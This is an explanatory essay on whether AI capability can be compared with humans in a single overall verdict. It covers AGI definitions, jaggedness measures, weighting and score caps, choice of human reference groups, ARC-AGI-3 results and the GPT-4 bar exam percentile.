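# Comparing AI with Humans Overall: Can General Capability Be Reduced to One Verdict?

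## What an overall comparison with humans claims

An overall comparison is a single verdict on whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is more or less capable than humans, taking all tasks together. People make one whenever they call a system "human-level" or argue over whether it is artificial general intelligence (AGI). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

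In 2026 prominent people in the field gave incompatible verdicts on whether AI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). In March Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed his company had reached it, according to Fried in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chaired the safety report, had already called the idea of AI reaching human level "meaningless" when he launched the report at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February, according to Das in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*. He said this was because AI systems are very good at many complex tasks and very bad at many simple ones. If that continues, he argued, there may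 never be an "AGI moment", and systems may acquire dangerous abilities without one.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke at the same summit and started from the same unevenness but reached a different conclusion. Asianet Newsable quoted him as saying, "A true general intelligence system shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness." He regards the weak spots as defects still to be repaired, and he put AGI five to eight years away. The AGI Friday newsletter post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* similarly defines AGI as the point at which no blatant deficiencies remain.

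Huang's claim looks much narrower as an answer to Fridman's question, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said yes, but added that Fridman "didn't say forever", and later in the same conversation put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero, according to Kahn's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026). Huang and Bengio may well agree about what current systems can do, but they used the same term to make different kinds of claim, based on different evidence.

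### Profiles and jaggedness

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. A capability profile covers many abilities and lists a system's scores by task or by ability, alongside the human baselines, without combining them.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), describes how to compare an AI system's general capability with that of humans. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. Testers give the system a range of unpublished tasks for each faculty, then give a large sample of adults the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. For each faculty, they calculate the percentage of people the system outscores. The proposal presents the ten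 percentages side by side and does not combine them into a single score.

Profiles of frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models available at a given date, are strikingly uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November on how the company uses its own coding agents, gives success rates of 79% for monitoring the training of new models, 35% for launching that training and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. (These figures come without a human baseline, so they don't show how often a person would have succeeded.)

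The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged". O'Toole (2026) traced its history in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In September 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven co-authors posted a paper on an experiment with knowledge workers that described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI does some tasks easily and fails at others that seem about as hard. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, presented "jagged intelligence" as his own phrase. Mollick replied with a link to the paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

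Karpathy's post *Jagged Intelligence* was a reaction to embarrassing failures. It listed models that said 9.11 was larger than 9.9, made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe and counted two r's in "barrier". Others could identify thousands of kinds of dogs and flowers but couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped. The Indian Express reported a later example, in which a Sri Lankan software engineer, Anuradha Weeraman, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they advised him to walk rather than drive.

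Examples of particular blunders like these soon become outdated, but Karpathy's remark about people has held up better. He wrote that in humans, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood". If that is roughly right, a single verdict on a person leaves out little, because someone who can solve competition mathematics can almost certainly compare two decimals. We can't safely infer the same about an AI system, so a single verdict on it leaves out more.

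Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn the word into a measurement. Jaggedness, in their sense, is how far a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the usual human pattern. People are uneven too, and a model with the same peaks and valleys as people counts as smooth. For each task they express the model's score as a distance from the human average, in standard deviations (the standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread), and they cap extreme values. Their jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the model's own list of results:

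J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here zᵢ is the result on task i, z̄ is the average over all N tasks, and Σ is the sum over those tasks. A system would score zero if its margin over or behind people were the same on every task. Morris and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two Google models, both since superseded, and two benchmarks, AIME 2025 (a school mathematics competition) and ARC-AGI-1 (a set of visual puzzles).

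| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

These two tests illustrate the method and are not endorsed as a measure of ability. Two tasks are far too few to measure ability, but they are enough to separate three claims that sound alike.

### Dominance, order and amount

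"Better at everything" is a claim of dominance, which means being at least as good at every task and better at one or more. In the table, Gemini 3 Pro dominates the human average because it scores higher on both tests, so no weighting of mathematics against puzzles can put it below that average.

Dominance is always relative to a list of tasks, and it is harder to achieve on a longer or more finely divided list. A system could outscore the median person on all ten of the faculties that Burnell and colleagues name and still fail many individual tasks, because each faculty score combines results from several tasks. The median is also an odd standard, because half the sample falls below it on any one faculty, so well over half will fall below it on at least one of the ten.

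Calling an AI "more capable on balance" than humans ranks it higher overall but allows that it may be worse at some tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far ahead of the average person at mathematics and clearly behind at visual puzzles. If the two tests count equally, it comes out ahead by 0.49, but if the puzzles get more than about two-thirds of the weight, it comes out behind. The verdict therefore depends on the weights as well as the model's scores. OpenAI's charter makes this type of claim when it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because "most" leaves room for work at which the systems are worse.

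"Twice as capable" and "58% of the way to human level" are claims about an amount, so they need more than a ranking. Kahn's article reports a real example, a 57% "AGI score" that a team including Bengio gave OpenAI's GPT-5. "Twice" makes sense only if zero means no capability at all, and "58% of the way" makes sense only if the start and finish are fixed and the steps between them are equal. In the table, 1.38 is nearly three times 0.49, but zero there means "average human". If Morris and colleagues had compared both models with a group half a standard deviation weaker at each task, the averages would have been 1.88 and 0.99, and the first would have been only about twice the second.

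### Five choices behind a verdict

Suppose two friends argue about whether a distance runner or a weightlifter is fitter. They have to choose what to test, and they settle on a 10-kilometre run and a deadlift. Including swimming would have made it a different contest. They can't add minutes to kilograms, so they convert each result into the percentage of people the athlete beats. To do that, they have to choose whether to compare the athletes with all adults or with members of sports clubs, and they choose all adults. The runner beats 98% of adults at running and 30% at lifting, while the weightlifter beats 40% at running and 95% at lifting.

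If the two events count equally, the lifter wins, 67.5 to 64. If running counts for 60% of the score, the runner wins, 70.8 to 62. If each athlete is judged by their worse event, as in a fitness test with a pass mark in every event, the lifter wins again, 40 to 30. The friends could agree on every running time and every weight lifted and still disagree about who is fitter.

Any overall comparison of AI with humans requires choosing the tasks, the reference humans, the scale, the weights (how much each task counts towards the overall score) and the rule for combining the results. Public arguments about AGI usually leave several of these choices unstated. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped to popularise the term, has described an AGI as an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, and Kahn responded by asking which things and which people. The table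 shows how three of the standards in circulation during 2026 deal with these questions.

| Choice | Fridman's question to Huang | OpenAI's charter | Burnell and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | Starting and growing a technology business | Economically valuable work | Unpublished tests of ten cognitive faculties |
| Reference humans | None named | "Humans", no group named | Representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education |
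| Scale | Company value in dollars | Better or worse than humans | Percentage of the sample outscored |
| Weights | Not needed for one task | Unstated | None across faculties |
| Combining rule | Pass at $1 billion | "Most", without saying whether by tasks, hours or pay | None; ten results side by side |

Dominance requires fewer choices than the other two claims. It needs only a list of tasks, a group of people, and a way to tell who did better at each task. Overall order needs all five choices, so two careful people with the same data can reach opposite verdicts. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, wrote in September 2026 that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions but still lacks essential faculties by others, and both can be true.

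### Why forecasters want one number

Forecasters have practical reasons to combine a profile of scores into a single number, even though that number depends on many unstated choices. A list of fifty scores has no single trend line, but forecasters can plot one number against time, extend the line, and read off the date when it crosses a level of interest, such as a human baseline.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues measured AI progress by the length of software tasks that AI agents complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a professional would need. That length was about 30 minutes and had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, agents would handle tasks of several days by 2030. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a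 year since late 2024, while OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, puts the gain at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Both rates appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on OpenAI's November update.

Forecasting questions also need an answer that someone can mark yes or no on a fixed date, and "Will AI match humans by 2030?" doesn't specify what to check. Question writers therefore substitute a test, a threshold and a deadline. Bengio and colleagues report one such forecast, in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 75% accuracy by 2030 on the undergraduate-level part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Contracts also need terms that can be checked. According to a 2024 report that Kahn cites, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as technology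 able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check the profits, but they would reveal little about what the technology can do.

The single quantity can stop tracking what people wanted to know. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this has happened with task length. He compared extrapolations from benchmark data, including some that use the ECI, with success rates on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found that the extrapolations dramatically overstated how long a research task an agent can finish. But OpenAI cautions that its researchers may change the mix of tasks they delegate as the agents improve, and if they delegate harder ones, success rates will lag behind ability. Still, benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, unlike much real work.

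Morris and colleagues raise a different worry, which applies even if the trend line is accurate. The abilities of jagged systems don't rise together, so a forecaster who extrapolates only the general level can't infer the rest from it and could miss a sudden jump in one ability. They give the example of a jump in automated detection of software flaws that arrives before power grids and banks are prepared for it.

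## How general models differ from calculators and other narrow tools

A pocket calculator beats every person at long multiplication, but nobody calls it more capable overall. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that "calculators outperform us in arithmetic, and chess programs beat us in chess". Bostrom expected the list of such tasks to grow, but thought the deeper issues would come only with a machine general enough to replace people at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that a self-driving car couldn't make a legal chess move if someone held a board up to its camera, and that the best chess program couldn't find its way to city hall.

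A person is worse than a calculator at arithmetic, so the person doesn't dominate the calculator. Saying that the person is more capable is therefore a claim about overall order. People usually dispute such claims, but nobody disputes this one, and a small calculation shows why.

### A million times faster at one thing

Suppose a list covers 100 equally weighted types of task, and a system's score on each is its speed divided by a typical person's. The person scores 1 on every type. A calculator scores 1,000,000 on arithmetic and 0 on the other 99, which it can't do. Its average is 1,000,000 ÷ 100, or 10,000, so by this measure it is ten thousand times as capable as the person.

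Every measurement in that sum is correct, but the result is absurd because an unlimited margin on one task can make up for failure on all the rest. If each task's score is capped at human level, the calculator's arithmetic score drops to 1 and its average to 1%.

Designers of real tests have also had to stop one extreme result from dominating an average. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that come without instructions, and scores depend on how few moves a player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, gives the example of a level that takes people 20 moves and that an AI finishes in 2 by exploiting a flaw. That ratio of 10 would swamp the game's average, so the designers limit the credit for any level to 1.15 times the human baseline. They also reward breadth, so a system that finishes only the first three of a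 game's five levels can't score above 40% for that game, however few moves it used.

The choice of limit matters a great deal for a system with many strengths, though it hardly matters for a calculator. For example, a language model might be ten times as fast as a person at 60 of the 100 types of task, half as fast at 30 and useless at 10.

| Most credit allowed per task | Calculator | Imaginary language model | Person |
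| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 10,000 | 6.15 | 1 |
| Twice human level | 0.02 | 1.35 | 1 |
| Human level | 0.01 | 0.75 | 1 |

The calculator stays behind the person under any score limit below 100 times human level, while the language model moves ahead once the limit passes about 1.4 times human level. If the limit is exactly human level, no system can score above 1, so the test can show that a system has caught up with people but not that it has overtaken them.

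If credit is capped at twice human level, the calculator comes out ahead of humans only when arithmetic gets more than half of the total weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any weighting of tasks is arbitrary, but the calculator falls short under nearly all of them.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its expected performance across a range of tasks. Performance on each task runs from 0 to 1, which caps how much any one task can add to the average. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems with the same average may still behave quite differently, because one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. The calculator's 1% average could also belong to a system that did all 100 types of task at a hundredth of human speed. They therefore want evaluators to look at how success falls as tasks get harder,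 as well as at the average.

### A grid of depth against breadth

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) treats depth and breadth separately instead of averaging them. Its grid has a row for each level of performance and two columns, Narrow and General. The examples below come from the paper and date from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
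| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowd workers hired online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
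| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet |

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a few exceptional scores don't raise it. In September 2023 the best chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they were Emerging overall. There is still no agreed share of tasks that counts as "most". Morris and colleagues expected it to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are also inconsistent and we still consider them generally intelligent.

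A calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic, which by the paper's standard should put it at Level 5 with Stockfish. The grid places it at Level 0 because it isn't AI, even though the paper's own principle is to judge systems by what they can do rather than how they do it. This inconsistency doesn't affect an overall comparison, because the calculator belongs in the Narrow column at any level.

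Later work has mostly adjusted the grid's generality columns. The DeepMind team only renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) added a "Broad" column between Narrow and General, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) set out several levels of generality for AI agents. Burnell and colleagues went further and proposed replacing the single judgement of breadth with measurements of ten faculties. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the grid's term "Competent" to define AGI. It does not count AlphaGo or AlphaFold as superintelligent because each excels in one domain, and it describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

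### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A grid records what a system can do on the day of the test. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, thinks this does not measure intelligence at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 rounds of practice and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's account the quick learner is far more intelligent. A fair comparison also has to allow for what each system started with, such as knowledge its programmers built in, and for how different the new task is from anything it has met.

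Chollet argues that unless a test accounts for training data and built-in knowledge, skill at one task reveals little about how a system would handle others, because developers can reach any level of skill at a task by supplying enough of either.

We admire a chess champion's mind and not a chess program's because a person's skill at chess is good evidence of general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A program may have reached the same standard by a method that is useless for anything except chess. People in AI often complain that critics move the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds. Chollet replies that this complaint confuses the engineers' intelligence with the thing they built. On his account, a calculator scores zero because it never learns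 anything, and it would still score zero with ten thousand extra functions.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's definition, once tied to one class of abstract puzzle, may end up measuring aptitude for that class. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) agrees with Chollet that speed of learning should be measured, but argues that there is no reason to use people as the yardstick, because human intelligence is itself a collection of specialised abilities. An overall comparison with humans has to use that yardstick. The puzzle objection is more practical, and it matters for the evidence on transfer below.

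### Savant systems

Today's chatbots don't fit neatly into either of the grid's columns. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop, calls them "savant systems". They go well beyond the "calculator-like kind of intelligence" of chess and Go programs and far exceed people in some ways, but they struggle with things most adults find basic, such as counting. Schneider points out that engineers would have to make such a system worse at some things before it could pass for a normal human.

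Under a strict reading of the definition, a calculator also counts as a savant system, because it combines one superhuman ability with many subhuman ones. The definition therefore also has to require breadth, meaning that a savant system handles many kinds of task, with some results above the human range and others below it. The imaginary language model in the worked example roughly fits this description. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the phrase "strange intelligence", partly because many autistic people object to the stereotype behind the word "savant".

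Like Bengio, Schneider warns that AI may never pass through a human-like stage, so anyone waiting for one could be caught off guard.

### Is a language model a bundle of calculators?

A sceptic can say that a language model's breadth is only a very large collection of narrow skills, each learned from data, and that adding more of them brings it no closer to general intelligence. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, argue that a student who passes the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, whereas a model's pass shows only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions. They compare concluding that high scores make a model more human-like to concluding that a calculator "understands" mathematics. Chollet told The Indian Express in the spring of 2026 that AI doesn't have general intelligence: "What it has is a lot of different skills."

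The objection makes a prediction that experiments can check. A bundle of skills should do well on tasks like those it was built from and collapse on anything else. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to a direct test. Its games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and players have to work out what the controls do and even what counts as winning. The official scores come from private games, deliberately unlike the published ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. (That is the meaning of the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games. It doesn't mean that every person can.)

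In March 2026 the results favoured the sceptics. The best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Researchers then gave it a harness, the software that feeds a model tasks and manages its tools and memory, with strategies that people had designed using a few of the published games. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. People seemed to have simply added another narrow tool to the bundle.

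By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, against a previous record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own method of carrying the model's reasoning forward between moves. With the second harness, the model needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a frontier model had worked out a game's rules, its efficiency was generally within the human range, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even at games that machines eventually won.

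The best current models can find the rules of a game that none of their makers had seen, which no collection of fixed skills could do, so the strong form of the objection is wrong about them. There is still evidence for a weaker form, that models learn readily near what they trained on and much less readily further away. Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles, though nobody outside the company knows whether it did. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that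 genre of game, but his test can't show what Anthropic used.

GPT-6 Astra is a later and stronger model, and the Witness results don't cover it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepted that it was a genuine advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he said the key unknown was how robustly it can model new situations, and he expected plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world work. ARC Prize doesn't claim that the model is AGI, since ARC Prize's games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals.

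Chollet's own definition also leaves room for doubt, because counting moves within a game captures only the experience gained there, not whatever practice on similar puzzles the model had in training. Move counts also leave out cost. The 62.7% run cost about $26,000 for a set of 55 games, while human testers cost roughly $13 for each game attempted, before bonuses.

### A difference of degree

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would resist the contrast between general models and narrow tools. They argue that all intelligences are narrow in some ways and that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general". People are helpless in the deep sea and can't sense electric fields in water. A dolphin that judged people by their echolocation would be as unfair as a person who called a self-driving car stupid for failing at chess.

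There seems to be no sharp boundary between narrow and general tools. LessWrong's *General intelligence*, a reference page on a discussion forum, describes the range between them in terms of how much of the work behind one ability carries over to another. Anyone who can drive a blue car can drive a red one, because the two tasks are nearly identical, while skill at noughts and crosses carries over to almost nothing. Most pairs of abilities fall somewhere in between, and people who disagree about general intelligence often disagree about where. The page also distinguishes "general" from "human-level", since a system might learn a wide variety of things and do all of them worse than we do.

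A difference of degree can still be enormous. In the worked example, the calculator could do 1 type of task in 100 and the imaginary model could do 90, so the calculator is clearly narrow even though there is no natural cut-off between 1 and 90. Systems also differ in whether they can gain new abilities. A calculator's abilities are fixed when it leaves the factory. AlphaGo improved greatly through practice, but only at Go. To use an example from LessWrong's page, it couldn't have tried to win by phoning its opponent in the middle of the night to spoil his sleep, because it had no means of learning about telephones, sleep or people. A system that can learn whole new subjects is general in a way that a system with a long but fixed list of abilities is not. Even this ability comes in degrees, as the Witness games suggest, so "general", like "tall", describes a range on a scale.

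### Letting both sides use the calculator

People use tools to do their accounts, and models often work with search engines and code. Allowing tools can completely change a comparison. In the earlier example of 100 types of task, a person with the calculator does arithmetic as well as the calculator does, since somebody has to press the keys in either case, and remains better at the other 99, so the person now dominates the calculator. A general system can gain a narrow one's strength by using it, which a calculator can't do with a person.

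When a model is compared with a person, the result depends on which of them has tools such as a calculator. If only the model has one, an arithmetic test compares the calculator with the person's mental arithmetic. If both have one, the test measures whether they know what to calculate.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and users interact with the complete system. They admit the awkward result that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of search if the system can look up the answers.

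Their rule gives people the same tools as the AI, whereas the 2023 grid had left open whether people should have tools in the comparison. Morris and colleagues thought the answer might depend on the task, giving the example of self-driving cars. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, it is useful to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the driver it would replace.

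GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on what it could carry over between moves. With the same reasoning effort setting, it scored 62.7% when it kept only the notes it chose to write down, and 98.6% when it kept its full reasoning. A person playing the game keeps a train of thought from one move to the next, which is a reason to treat the higher score as the fairer comparison. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the notes alone, and it now reports both scores. In a separate trial, the model could also write and run its own programs, and it built maze solvers and planners for particular games. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

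Having a tool is also different from knowing when to use it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, failing repeatedly while working on a chess endgame. It had loaded a chess library that could have checked whether its proposed positions were legal, but it didn't use the library for that. Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a measure of this ability, the Tool Dexterity Index. Each opportunity to use a tool scores +1 for the best use, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, and the total is divided by the number of opportunities. An agent with ten opportunities that made the best use of a tool seven times, misused one once and ignored a better one twice would score 0.5.

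The same ability helps explain why the calculator didn't replace the accountant. The Indian Express noted that the pocket calculator could add and multiply much faster than a person but never became a substitute for one. The economist Alex Imas explained to the newspaper that most jobs involve many different tasks, so if a machine takes over only some of them, the worker may have more time for "bigger things".

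Suppose an accountant spends a fifth of the week on sums. A machine that does sums a million times faster cuts that time to almost nothing, so the accountant can do 25% more work. A machine a billion times faster would add no noticeable gain. A model that took over four-fifths of the work would raise the accountant's output fivefold, and the number of accountants would then depend on how much more accounting people wanted to buy.

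## Choosing the humans and converting scores to a human scale

A model can outscore one group of people and score lower than another on the same test. Mollick gave an example in *Superhuman?*, a 2024 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, non-specialists score about 35% and experts score about 90% in their own fields. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 had scored 86%.

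But no single expert scores 90% on the whole quiz. A law professor who got 90% in one subject and 35% in the other 56 would average about 36%. The 90% is the score of a committee with a specialist for every subject, so Llama 3 was well ahead of a typical expert and a little behind the committee.

### Averages, champions and committees

Burnell and colleagues chose adults with at least an upper secondary education because real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people usually gain at school and finish developing as adults. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, would rather compare AI with a random member of the world's population. They criticize AI researchers for often using whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online crowd workers. The world's population includes people who left school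 early, have forgotten most of what they learned there or are declining mentally in old age. Including them lowers the average on most academic tests, so a model could score above the world average but below the average for Burnell's sample.

Comparing a model with the best human is awkward because the best score depends on how many people take the test. If scores follow a bell curve, the top scorer will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average in a group of 100 people, and about 3.9 in a group of 10,000. Burnell and colleagues say that beating everyone in the sample would be a somewhat stronger test than reaching its 99th percentile, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to measure. They also warn that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability, so even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten of their faculties would need further scrutiny.

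Epoch AI's 2025 *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compared OpenAI's o4-mini-medium with human teams on 23 FrontierMath questions. About forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and each team had four and a half hours and internet access. The model solved 22% of the questions, more than the average team but fewer than the eight teams combined, counting a question as solved if any team solved it.

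A combined score can rise but not fall as more teams join, even if the average stays the same. If eight teams each had an independent one-in-five chance on every question, each would solve about 20% of the questions, and together they would solve about 83%. For a fair comparison with the committee, the model would have needed eight attempts too.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. People differ in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks, no agreed way to combine the results and no fixed limit on time or computing power. Majumdar adds that even a representative sample wouldn't settle the matter, because people are good mainly at the kinds of tasks their surroundings have prepared them for. This is a strong objection to using "human-level" on its own, but not to a comparison that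 names its group and its test. For example, "outscored 62% of first-time candidates on this exam" is definite enough to be true or false.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known case of a verdict that changed with the reference group is GPT-4's bar exam result. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compared the same score with other groups of test takers. The table shows the approximate percentage of each group that GPT-4 outscored.

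| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates in Illinois | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

OpenAI didn't document the source of its percentile, but it matches a chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers.

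The last row can be calculated from the one above it. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, so 69 in every 100 pass. GPT-4 outscored 62 of the 100, including the 31 who failed, so it outscored 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives about 48%, the figure in its conversion table for a score of 300.) GPT-4 was reported to beat nine out of ten candidates, but it scored slightly below the middle of those who passed, and close to the bottom of that group on essays.

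Martínez's last two rows are estimates. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out their spread from the average score and New York's pass rate. The researchers who had run the simulated exam rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, a 2023 news report. Martínez also doubted the essay marks, because the graders hadn't used the official marking guidelines or received the official training.

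The instructions given to the model mattered as much as the choice of people to compare it with. When Martínez simply asked GPT-4 to answer each multiple-choice question, it got 70.9% right, which would put it at the 48th percentile among candidates who passed. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5% right, which would put it at the 82nd. That 34-point difference is twice the change in GPT-4's multiple-choice percentile when the comparison group changes from July candidates to those who passed.

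### Measuring distance in standard deviations

A percentile can't distinguish a model that narrowly beats everyone from one that beats everyone easily. The distances behind the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues can, up to a cap of 3 standard deviations in either direction:

z = max(−3, min(3, (x − μ) / σ))

Here x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation. These are the raw figures for their two Gemini models:

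| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (marks out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |

In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 − 6.24 = 6.96 marks above the human average, and 6.96 ÷ 3.5 = +1.99. On the visual puzzles it scored 23.2 percentage points below the human average, and −23.2 ÷ 22.8 = −1.02. If human scores follow a bell curve, these results put it in about the top 3% of people in mathematics and the bottom 16% on the puzzles. The two results average 0.49, and each is 1.50 away from that average, so the jaggedness index is 1.50. With only two tasks, the index is always half the gap between the two results. By the same steps, Gemini 3 Pro is less jagged than Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly because it improved so much at the puzzles.

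However, the two tests compare the models with different kinds of people. Students have to qualify for the AIME through an earlier competition, and Morris and colleagues treat them as experts. The human average on ARC-AGI-1 comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024), which gave the puzzles to 1,729 people. So Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 0.49 doesn't measure how far it is above any actual group.

Most ordinary adults would get very few AIME questions right. If they replaced the qualifiers as the comparison group, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average would then rise from 0.49 to 0.99 and its index from 1.50 to 2.01, while Gemini 3 Pro's average would rise from 1.38 to 1.74 and its index from 0.91 to 1.26. With the same answers, both models would look more capable and more jagged.

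Morris and colleagues say that data on average adults may be easier to find, while experts are the better comparison for a question such as whether a model could help with cyberattacks. Either baseline is reasonable, but averaging across the two makes the result hard to interpret. The puzzle baseline is also uncertain. LeGris and Vong estimate that the true average lies between 55.9% and 68.9%, which would put Gemini 3 Pro between 0.27 and 0.84 standard deviations above it.

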